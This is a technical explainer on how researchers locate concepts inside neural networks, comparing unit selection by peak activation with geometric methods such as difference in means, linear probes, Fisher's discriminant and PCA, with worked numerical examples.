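# Finding concepts in neural networks: selection by peak activation and geometric methods

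## What it means to find a concept in a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they don't specify what each number is for, and a finished network comes with no list of what it has learned. Researchers who study the inside of networks therefore search for concepts by asking whether anything in the arithmetic stands for "dog", "French text" or "praise", and if so, where it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that keeps its identity from one context to another. Such a concept need not have a name in any human language, though most of the research concerns concepts that do.

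Researchers search a network for a concept in two main ways. In selection by peak activation, they examine the network's components one at a time, looking at the inputs on which each is most active. In geometric methods, they treat many components together as the coordinates of a space and look there for a direction, a subspace (all the combinations of several directions) or a curved surface that corresponds to the concept. The two approaches can give different results for the same network.

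### Layers, units and activations

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The smallest component is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Networks for images use convolutional filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and give one activation at each position. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate set of activations for each token. A transformer has blocks of neurons, called MLPs, and a residual stream, a running total to which each block adds its output.

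If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations on one input form a list of a thousand numbers, called the activation vector, which marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A unit is one coordinate that researchers can read separately: a neuron, a filter, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any single number computed from the input, including a score along a direction. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing the two ways of searching because it keeps units and directions separate.

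### Directions and projections

Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations can be positive or negative. A cat in the picture moves the activation vector along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An outdoor setting moves it along (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to the first. Projection scores a picture for "cat" by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the cat direction and adding the results: 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2. Because the direction has length 1, the score is how far the activation vector reaches along it.

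| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Projection onto "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat indoors | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Empty garden | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Cat in a wide open field | 11 | −2 | 5 |

Unit 1 is more active on the empty garden than on the indoor cat, and unit 2 is more active on the blank wall than on the cat in the field, so no threshold on either unit separates the two cat pictures from the others. Any threshold between 0 and 5 on the projection does separate them. Each unit's highest activation is still on a picture of a cat, so someone who looked only at that picture might take either unit for a cat unit.

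Reading unit 1 by itself is the same as projecting onto the direction (1, 0), so the units are a few of the many possible directions. Whether the unit axes deserve special attention depends on where they are in the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain this with word embeddings, the vectors in which a language model first stores its words. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though every coordinate now means something else. The original coordinates were therefore not special. This doesn't work in an MLP block, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage concepts to align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. With such a basis, it makes sense to ask what a neuron stands for,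 though the question may not have a simple answer.

A concept may also need two directions, one for how it changes the activations and one for detecting it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector. Suppose "cat" moves the activations along (1, 0) and "happy" moves them along (0.6, 0.8), which is not at right angles to (1, 0). If the cat score is the dot product with (1, 0), a happy text with no cat in it scores 0.6. With (1, −0.75) instead, that text scores 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and a cat still scores 1. So the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best one for adding it.

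### Local, distributed and overlapping representations

A local representation uses one unit for each concept, while a distributed representation uses many units together, each of which gives little information about the concept alone. Representations can be distributed to different degrees. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes concepts that involve two to five neurons from those that involve a tenth or a fifth of a layer, and from those that don't align with the neurons.

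The choice of concept also matters. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) borrows an example from neuroscience in which on-or-off units represent coloured shapes. With one unit for each pairing, such as "red square", the code is local. With one unit for "red" and another for "square", the colour is local but the red square is spread over two units. A third code assigns binary numbers to sixteen coloured shapes and needs only four units. A weighted sum of these units cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes, though the units together determine the object completely.

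A unit that is active on several apparently unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Both units in the cat table are polysemantic, since each varies with cats and with the outdoors. Whether concepts are unrelated is a human judgement. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept in its own right, even though people may have no word for it.

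In superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has units by using directions that overlap. This is a proposed cause of polysemantic units. A space of *n* dimensions can contain only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A concept that is present therefore also changes the scores of concepts whose directions overlap with its own, which is called interference. For example, three concepts can be stored in a plane along directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the interference by setting the negative values to zero. When all three are present equally, their vectors cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

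*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic units are not proof of superposition. The cat and outdoor directions above are two directions at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so they don't overlap, and rotating the axes would give each concept its own unit. To establish superposition in a layer, researchers have to identify more concept directions than the layer has dimensions.

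Most of this reasoning rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions and that an activation vector is roughly a sum of them, each multiplied by the strength of its concept on that input. There is good evidence for the weak version, which covers only some concepts, but there are counterexamples to the strong version, which covers all of them, so Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Garg and colleagues instead divide it into a claim about storage (activations are sums of directions) and a claim about access (a projection recovers each concept's strength). The storage claim can be true even when the access claim is false.

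If a layer stores its concepts as overlapping directions, researchers can try to list them by training a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the layer's activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that first computes the activations of its latents, *f*ᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ), from the layer's activation vector **x**. There are usually many more latents than units in the layer. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as **x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …, where each latent has its own fixed direction **d**ᵢ. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the *f*ᵢ, which pushes most latents to zero on any one input. A common variant, the Top-K autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values. Training uses neither labels nor the original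 network's output. A latent is therefore a unit whose activations researchers can rank, and it also has a direction in the original layer.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

A unit's activation or a projection becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold and selects every input whose value is above it. The following made-up counts describe a detector run on 1,000 texts, 100 of which contain the concept.

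| Score | With the concept | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 5 |
| Middle | 60 | 95 |
| Low | 20 | 800 |

Precision is the share of selected inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that the detector selects. A threshold that admits only high scores selects 25 texts, 20 of them correctly, so precision is 80% and recall is 20%. A lower threshold that also admits the middle group selects 180 texts, 80 of them correctly, so precision falls to 44% and recall rises to 80%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from 0.32 to 0.57. Accuracy is a poor measure with these counts because a detector that selected nothing would be right 90% of the time.

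AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of concept-free inputs that the detector wrongly selects, as the threshold moves from high to low. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains the area more simply as the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The example with the concept scores higher in 76,800 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

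Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how common the concept is. If there were 9,000 texts without the concept instead of 900, with the same share of them above each threshold, recall and AUROC would not change, but precision at the lower threshold would drop from 44% to 7%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people misjudge detectors of rare things for this reason. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when nearly all the texts it flags lack the concept.

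Papers differ in how they use the terms "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues measure how well a concept predicts a unit's activity, rather than how well the unit predicts the concept, so their "recall" is what most authors call precision, and vice versa. One of their examples shows why both numbers matter. A unit is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. As a detector of pets, it has perfect precision and recall. As a detector of animals, it also has perfect precision, since every picture that activates it shows an animal, but its recall is only one half. Measuring recall requires the inactive pictures too, so someone who inspects only the active ones cannot tell "pet" from "animal".

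### Three claims about a unit or direction

"This unit stands for dogs" can mean that the unit is active when a dog is present, that it is active only then, or that the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues test these three claims separately and call them sensitivity, specificity and downstream effect.

Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that the unit detects. To estimate it, researchers need inputs chosen because they contain the concept, including those that don't activate the unit. Precision is the share of detected inputs that contain the concept. A unit's most active inputs provide evidence about precision, but only for the range of activations they cover. Precision differs from "specificity", which in statistics usually means the share of concept-free inputs that the detector leaves out. At the lower threshold in the table, specificity is 89%, but more than half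 of the selected texts lack the concept.

Whether the network uses a concept is a separate question from both. In Olah's code with one unit for each coloured shape, adding up the units for red circle, red square and so on detects red without error. But Olah argues that this code has no "red" feature, because the sum exists only when an outsider computes it. Researchers test whether a network uses something by changing its activations. In ablation, they remove an activation by setting it to zero or to its average, and see how the output changes. In steering, they add to the activations along a direction, or fix a latent at some value, and check whether the output changes in the way expected for that concept. Even when such a test succeeds, other structures in the network may carry the same concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models, where a direction that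 switches the behaviour on and off may be only one of several structures that produce it.

### Three choices in every method

Anyone searching for a concept must choose which axes to search, which statistic to score them by, and whether to use labelled examples. The axes may be neurons, latents or arbitrary directions. The statistic may be the peak activation, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, accuracy over the whole range of scores, or the effect on the output. Labels may come from an annotated dataset, human raters or another model, and may apply to a whole input or to single tokens or pixels.

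| Procedure | Axes | Statistic | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect each neuron's most activating inputs | Neurons | Peak | No |
| Do the same for an autoencoder's latents | Latents | Peak | No |
| Pick the neuron with the best AUROC for a concept | Neurons | Whole range | Yes |
| Subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | Any direction | Mean difference | Yes |
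| Train a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) | Any direction | Whole range | Yes |
| Ablate neurons one by one | Neurons | Effect on output | No |

The choices are largely independent. One can inspect the inputs that most activate an arbitrary direction, or use labels to choose among latents that an autoencoder learned without labels. But comparisons often change several choices at once. If a linear probe detects a concept better than a neuron picked by its top examples, the advantage could come from searching all directions, using the whole range of activations, or using labels. Picking the neuron by its AUROC on the same labelled examples removes the last two differences. In a layer of a thousand neurons, the probe still has a thousand weights to fit, while the other method only selects one neuron, so a fair test scores both on held-out examples.

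## Selecting units by their strongest activations

Selection by peak activation comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing it pictures, and found one cell that was most active when the cat saw an edge at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call the inputs that most activate a cell its preferred stimuli. Researchers can also look for the preferred stimuli of units in a neural network, where they can record every unit on millions of inputs.

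### Collecting top examples

The researcher runs a large dataset through the network, gives each input a score for the unit, sorts the inputs by score and looks at the *k* highest, called the top-*k* examples. If they all show dogs, the researcher labels the unit "dog". A filter or a language model's neuron has many activations on a single input, so the score has to combine them into one number, usually by taking the largest or the average. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives nine as a common choice of *k* for images.

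The method is attractive because it needs no training or labels, and one pass over the data is enough for all units. People can also judge the results by looking at them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski (2020) tested how well these images help people predict what activates a filter. Participants saw images that strongly activate a filter, then chose which of two new images would also do so. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

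It isn't always clear from a unit's top images which part of the picture matters. If one shows a bird on a branch, the unit may depend on either. To find the part that matters, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, took each unit's top images from a set of 200,000, made about 5,000 copies of each with a small patch over a different place, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of their network, the area that mattered was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the architecture allows an area 195 pixels wide.

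Top examples can also give too narrow a picture of a unit. Nine images may show only one of several kinds of image that activate it, and a dataset may lack the inputs that would activate it most. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a latent whose top examples were mostly about recent celebrities, even though texts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

### Synthesising an input

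In activation maximisation, researchers construct an input instead of searching for one. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009. If *a*(**x**) is the unit's activation on image **x**, the goal is to find

**x**\* = arg max *a*(**x**).

The usual procedure starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

**x**ₜ₊₁ = **x**ₜ + ε ∂*a*(**x**ₜ)/∂**x**ₜ,

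where ε sets the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The result is generally a local maximum, so a different image might activate the unit more.

An image **x** optimised only to maximise a unit's activation *a*(**x**) often looks like noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a network's "bell pepper" output but that no person would recognise as a pepper. One remedy is to maximise *a*(**x**) − *R*(**x**), where *R* penalises unnatural images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Another is to train a second network, *G*, to draw realistic images from a short code **h**, and then search for the code that maximises *a*(*G*(**h**)). This gives much more natural pictures, though some of their content may come from *G*'s training rather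 than from the unit.

Different random starts often lead to similar images, so the method can miss variety, just as a small *k* can. The image may also activate another unit more than the intended one. For example, maximising the output for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the output for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. The simpler method of showing natural images was more informative in Borowski's experiment, where people who saw synthetic images instead were right only 82% of the time. Someone can also alter a network so that its synthetic images mislead, as a later section explains.

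Optimising text requires a different search procedure, because tokens can't change by small amounts. In tests on SAE latents, *ContextBench* found that optimised text almost always produced higher activations than the top examples from a corpus.

### The 75% precision rule

To count how many units detect something recognisable, researchers need a rule for deciding when a unit's top examples agree. Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to judge them. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, showing only the relevant region of each. The worker named their common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and put the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. To check quality, the set also included three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as not fitting before they could submit their answers.

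A unit's precision was the share of the 60 images that fitted the theme. In their analysis of what units detect, Zhou and colleagues included only units with precision above 75%, or at least 46 images. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold.

This is precision at a very high threshold that admits only 60 inputs, so it cannot be used to estimate recall. The workers also chose the theme after seeing the images, so they could pick whichever description fitted most of the images. Precision for a concept chosen in advance could be lower.

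### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' judgements with pictures that already had labels, most of them pixel by pixel. Their dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours. For each filter *k*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every image **x** through the network and record the activation map *A*ₖ(**x**), which has one activation *a*ₖ for each position.
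2. Choose the threshold *T*ₖ that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed, over all positions in all images: P(*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture by interpolation, which gives *S*ₖ(**x**). The binary mask *M*ₖ(**x**) consists of the pixels where *S*ₖ(**x**) ≥ *T*ₖ.
4. Compare the mask with *L*(**x**), the pixels that have the concept's label, by computing intersection over union (IoU):

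 IoU = Σ |*M*ₖ(**x**) ∩ *L*(**x**)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(**x**) ∪ *L*(**x**)|

5. Count the filter as a detector of the concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest IoU.

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images with labels of the same category as the concept. Suppose a filter's masks cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 2,000, and the two overlap on 200. The union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 200 = 2,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/2,800, or about 0.07. The filter counts as a dog detector, even though its precision is only 20% and its recall only 10%.

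IoU partly reflects recall, since every dog pixel outside the mask increases the union. But fixing the masks at 0.5% of the pixels limits the IoU a filter can reach for a common concept. If the sky covers 20% of the pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every pixel in the masks is sky. With masks of this size, no filter can pass the IoU cut-off for a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The tests on labelled images cover what a filter does below *T*ₖ.

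Network Dissection needs no training, but it needs a large set of detailed labels and can only find concepts in that set. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labels by using CLIP, a model that scores how well any phrase matches any picture. The method averages a filter's activations over each picture, then chooses from a list of 20,000 words the one whose CLIP scores best match those averages across pictures. Cosine similarity, a simple measure of the match, worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures on which the filter isn't very active. The measure used instead gives more weight to the pictures with the highest average activations. The method labelled five layers of a standard image network in four minutes.

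### Descriptions and searches in language models

For language models, researchers have also automated the reading of top examples. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of a smaller model, GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation on each token, and had it write a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

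Researchers now mostly apply this method to SAE latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, uses the ten sentences that activate each latent most. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated that describing a million latents with their version would cost $200. They also found that descriptions based only on top examples were often concise and accurate for those examples, but didn't cover the latent's other activations. Sampling examples evenly from the whole range of activations sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful.

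In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that using only the top examples makes sense for neurons, whose activations are often noisy, but that the whole range of activations is worth examining for units designed to represent one concept. They divide a unit's activations into 20 bands and sample 100 examples, giving extra weight to bands that contain few.

One way to check a description is to write new text that fits it and see whether the text activates the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a latent that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, describes as instructions for web development. Texts written from that description didn't activate the latent at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that even a description that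 passes such a test may not tell us what the latent does to the model's output, because it is based only on what activates the latent.

These methods start from a unit and look for its concept. A researcher can also start from a concept by writing several prompts about it, recording each latent's activation on every token, and keeping the latents with the highest values. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) scores a whole text on a latent by max-pooling, which means taking the latent's largest activation over the text's tokens.

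A search that uses only prompts about the concept can pick out latents that are highly active on almost any text, so it helps to include examples without the concept. *ESSI* (2026), which studies an image generator, gets both kinds of example from the same picture. It inserts the name of a concept into prompts such as "a … in the jungle", generates the pictures, and uses a second model to mark where the concept appears. This separates the latents' activations on the concept from those on the background. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses texts labelled as having or lacking the concept. It max-pools each latent's activations over each text and keeps the latent with the best AUROC. The selection therefore uses only the peak activation within each text, but takes the scores of all the texts into account.

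### Peak, mean, frequency and mean difference

Researchers sometimes say that a unit "responds to" a concept without making clear which statistic they mean. They may mean the peak, the mean difference, the mean activation, or the activation frequency, which is the share of inputs or tokens on which the unit is active. In the made-up example below, each of three units has one score for each of six texts.

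| Text | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Dog 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Dog 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| No dog 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| No dog 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| No dog 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

| Statistic | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak on dog texts | 12 | 10 | 6 | A |
| Mean on dog texts | 4 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Frequency on dog texts | 33% | 67% | 100% | C |
| Mean difference | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | C |

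All three units activate most strongly on a text about a dog, but only unit C, which has the lowest peak, separates the dog texts from the others, with any threshold between 3 and 4. Unit A is inactive on two of the three dog texts, and unit B is as active on average on texts without dogs as on texts with them. Someone who looked only at each unit's top text might call all three dog units.

Frequency also depends on which texts are used. Over all six texts, unit B has the highest frequency (83%, compared with 67% for unit C) because it is active on every text without a dog. Most text in a general corpus lacks the concept, so a frequency measured there may carry little information about the concept.

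Peaks are also hard to compare between units because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. If unit C is a ReLU neuron, we could triple its incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three. The network's output would not change, but unit C's peak would rise from 6 to 18, the highest of the three units. Its mean and mean difference would also triple, but its frequency and AUROC would stay the same. Scales also differ between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* counts a latent as active if its maximum exceeds 0.1 in one model and 100 in another. Network Dissection avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each filter. *ContextBench* instead divides each latent's activation by its maximum on corpus examples.

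The same distinction applies within a single text. Suppose a unit's activations on one four-token text are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and on another they are 3, 3, 3 and 3. The first text has the higher peak (8 against 3), but the second has the higher mean (3 against 2) and the higher frequency (active on 100% of tokens against 25%). The peak suits a concept that one word can express, while the mean or frequency may suit a style or topic that runs through the whole text. A longer text also gives the unit more chances to reach a high peak. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) averages over tokens to allow for prompts of different lengths. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compute how frequently a latent is active across a text's tokens, then look for the frequency threshold that best matches the text's labels.

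Even a careful paper can be unclear about how it combines activations across tokens. The formula in *AxBench* takes the maximum, but the results section describes a mean.

### Top examples for any direction

These statistics apply to any direction, not just to neurons and latents, because researchers can sort inputs by their projection onto it. In the earlier table of four pictures, sorting by projection onto the cat direction puts the two cat pictures first. Activation maximisation also works for directions, since it requires only a number to maximise.

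De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, do both in a language model. They score a text **x** for a direction **v** by

*s*(**v**, **x**) = maxₜ cos(**v**, **h**ₜ(**x**)),

where **h**ₜ is the activation vector at token *t*. The cosine is the projection onto a direction of length 1, divided by the length of the activation vector, so a token can't score highly just because all its activations are large. The researchers searched 10 million tokens of web text for the highest scores. They also trained a copy of the model to write high-scoring text when given a direction.

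One test used 334 difference-in-means directions, each computed from 48 texts with a known concept and 48 without it. For each direction, another model was given eight texts and chose the concept from ten descriptions. It was right 61% of the time with the best passages from the search, 96% with the generated texts, and 99% with labelled examples. The directions clearly contained the information, so the search scored lower because of limits in the corpus or in choosing passages by their peak activation.

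Generated texts were less useful for describing SAE latents, even though they activated 89% of the latents tested and exceeded the corpus peak for about 30%. A model that used descriptions based on generated texts recognised only 38% of the passages that activated a latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to the generated texts being too similar to one another, since training rewarded only the strength of the match.

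The choice of axes still affects what the top examples show. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of one layer, the number of distinct concepts that Network Dissection found fell by 80%. In that network, a random direction is therefore less likely than a filter to have recognisable top examples. But researchers can also choose a direction using labelled examples or the structure of the activations.

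## Finding directions and subspaces

To find a direction for a concept, a researcher usually collects inputs with the concept and inputs without it, runs them through the network and records the activation vector **x** for each at some layer. If the inputs are texts, the researcher must also choose which tokens to use. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the vector at the full stop of each true or false statement, because replacing the activations around that point changed the model's answer. Wu and colleagues used every token and gave each one the label of its whole text.

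### Difference in means

The simplest method subtracts the average vector without the concept, **μ**₋, from the average with it, **μ**₊:

**w** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

The score of a new input is **w** · **x**. The method needs labelled examples with and without the concept, but not many. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts of each kind per concept.

The difference in means also solves a least-squares problem. Let *t* be 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others, and suppose we predict the activations from this label, as **x** ≈ **b** + *t* **w**. The difference in means is the **w** with the smallest squared error, so it estimates how the activations change, on average, when the concept is present. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) also writes this **w** as cov(**x**, *t*)/var(*t*).

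The difference in means includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets. In a true statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", the city and the country are also closely associated. In a true negated statement such as "The city of Tokyo is not in Poland", they are only weakly associated. Suppose truth moves the activations by (1, 0) and close association moves them by (0, 1). The difference in means is then (1, 1) for plain statements and (1, −1) for negated ones. These directions are at right angles, and pooling plain and negated statements gives (1, 0), the direction for truth alone. The two directions would be nearly opposite if association had a much larger effect than truth, and nearly the same if truth had a much larger effect. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, the directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles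 further on, and aligned in later layers.

### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A logistic probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the concept is present:

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses **w** and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, added up over the labelled examples:

−[*t* log *p* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*)]

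The probe needs the same labels as the difference in means, but it optimises how well the scores separate the two groups. With few examples it can fit chance patterns in the training set, so researchers often add a penalty on large weights.

In work on image networks, the weight vector of such a classifier is a concept activation vector, or CAV. The usual classifier there is a linear support vector machine, which maximises the gap between the groups instead of minimising cross-entropy. A related procedure, TCAV, uses the vector to estimate whether the concept raises one of the network's outputs, *f*. It takes the inputs that contain the concept and reports the share of them for which

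∇*f*(**x**) · **w** > 0,

meaning that a small step along **w** would increase *f*. A share near one half suggests that the concept has little influence.

### Fisher's discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant corrects the difference in means for noise that several units share:

**w** = **S**⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)

Here **S** is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies, and how much each pair of units varies together, among inputs with the same label. The resulting direction maximises the ratio of the squared gap between the two groups' average scores to the variance of the scores within a group.

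This correction takes more data, since **S** has about 500,000 distinct entries for a layer of a thousand units. With fewer examples than units, **S** has no inverse and the formula needs adjustment. The correction also depends on the data set. Marks and Tegmark recommend it for new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples, and use the plain difference in means elsewhere.

### Principal components

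Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to the examples with the concept, it gives the **w** of length 1 that maximises

Σ (**w** · (**x** − **μ**₊))².

This method requires only examples that contain the concept. But subtracting **μ**₊ removes whatever the examples have in common, which may be the concept itself. The method can find the concept if the concept's strength varies a lot between examples. Otherwise it finds some other difference between them, such as length or topic.

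Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies PCA to differences between pairs of examples. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, the researcher pools the examples with and without the concept, pairs them at random, and scales each difference to length 1:

**δ** = (**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)/|**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ|

The first principal component of these differences is the direction. The pairing ignores the labels, so the direction matches the concept only if the concept is the main source of variation in the pool. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so determining which end means "present" requires some labelled examples.

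### One data set, four directions

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-dimensional example in which these methods disagree. Inputs with the concept have mean activations (1.5, 0), and inputs without it have (−1.5, 0). Within each group, the activations are normally distributed, with variance 1.02 for unit 1, variance 0.15 for unit 2, and covariance −0.30.

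The difference in means is (3, 0), which points along unit 1. For Fisher's discriminant we need the inverse of **S**. Its determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

**S**⁻¹(3, 0) = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3)/0.063 = (0.45, 0.90)/0.063,

which points along (1, 2). The table adds the two PCA methods, for equally large groups, and gives every direction length 1. For LAT it omits the scaling of each pair's difference, which would change the numbers slightly.

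| Method | Examples it uses | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | With and without | (1, 0) | 0.982 |
| Fisher's discriminant | With and without | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.999 |
| PCA of the positives | With only | (0.95, −0.30) | 0.973 |
| LAT | A mixed pool | (0.995, −0.095) | 0.979 |

Unit 2 has the same average in both groups, and its AUROC alone is 0.5, but the best detector gives it twice the weight of unit 1 because it carries information about the noise in unit 1. When noise raises unit 1 by 1, it lowers unit 2 by about 0.3 on average, so adding twice unit 2 cancels more than half that noise. The gap between the groups' average scores stays at 3, while the variance within a group falls from 1.02 to 0.42. With a threshold halfway between the group averages, the error rate falls from 6.9% to 1.0%. A logistic probe trained on enough of these data would also approach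 the direction (1, 2).

PCA of the positives does well here only because the noise happens to be largest along unit 1, where the concept is. If unit 2 had most of the noise, PCA would return a direction close to (0, 1), which carries almost no information about the concept.

### Reading and writing directions

The difference in means gives the direction in which the concept moves the activations, here (1, 0), and Fisher's discriminant gives the best direction to project onto to detect the concept, here (1, 2). These directions differ, as with "cat" and "happy" in the first section. We can call them the writing direction and the reading direction. Haufe and colleagues, who work on brain recordings, call them an activation pattern and an extraction filter.

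In their simplest case, one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the reading direction is (1, −1), which gives the second electrode as much weight as the first even though it records none of the signal. A surgeon who used large classifier weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place. For the same reason, a linear probe's large weights don't show which neurons carry a concept.

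A reading direction **w** can be converted into the matching writing direction **a**. If **T** is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both groups together, the formula for a single direction is

**a** = **Tw**/var(**w** · **x**).

In the example, the distance between the groups raises the variance of unit 1 to 3.27, so **T**(1, 2) = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the result is (1, 0), the direction of the difference in means. The two directions coincide if the units are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is rare in real recordings. If the data are poorly chosen, so that the score also tracks something else that differs between the groups, the formula will include that in the writing direction.

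Pahde and colleagues tested the distinction in image classifiers by adding known concepts to the pictures, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They compared each direction with the change between versions of a picture with and without the concept. The difference in means was closer to this change than the weights of a support vector machine were, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on three data sets. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. The theory predicts both results, since each method did best on the quantity it optimises.

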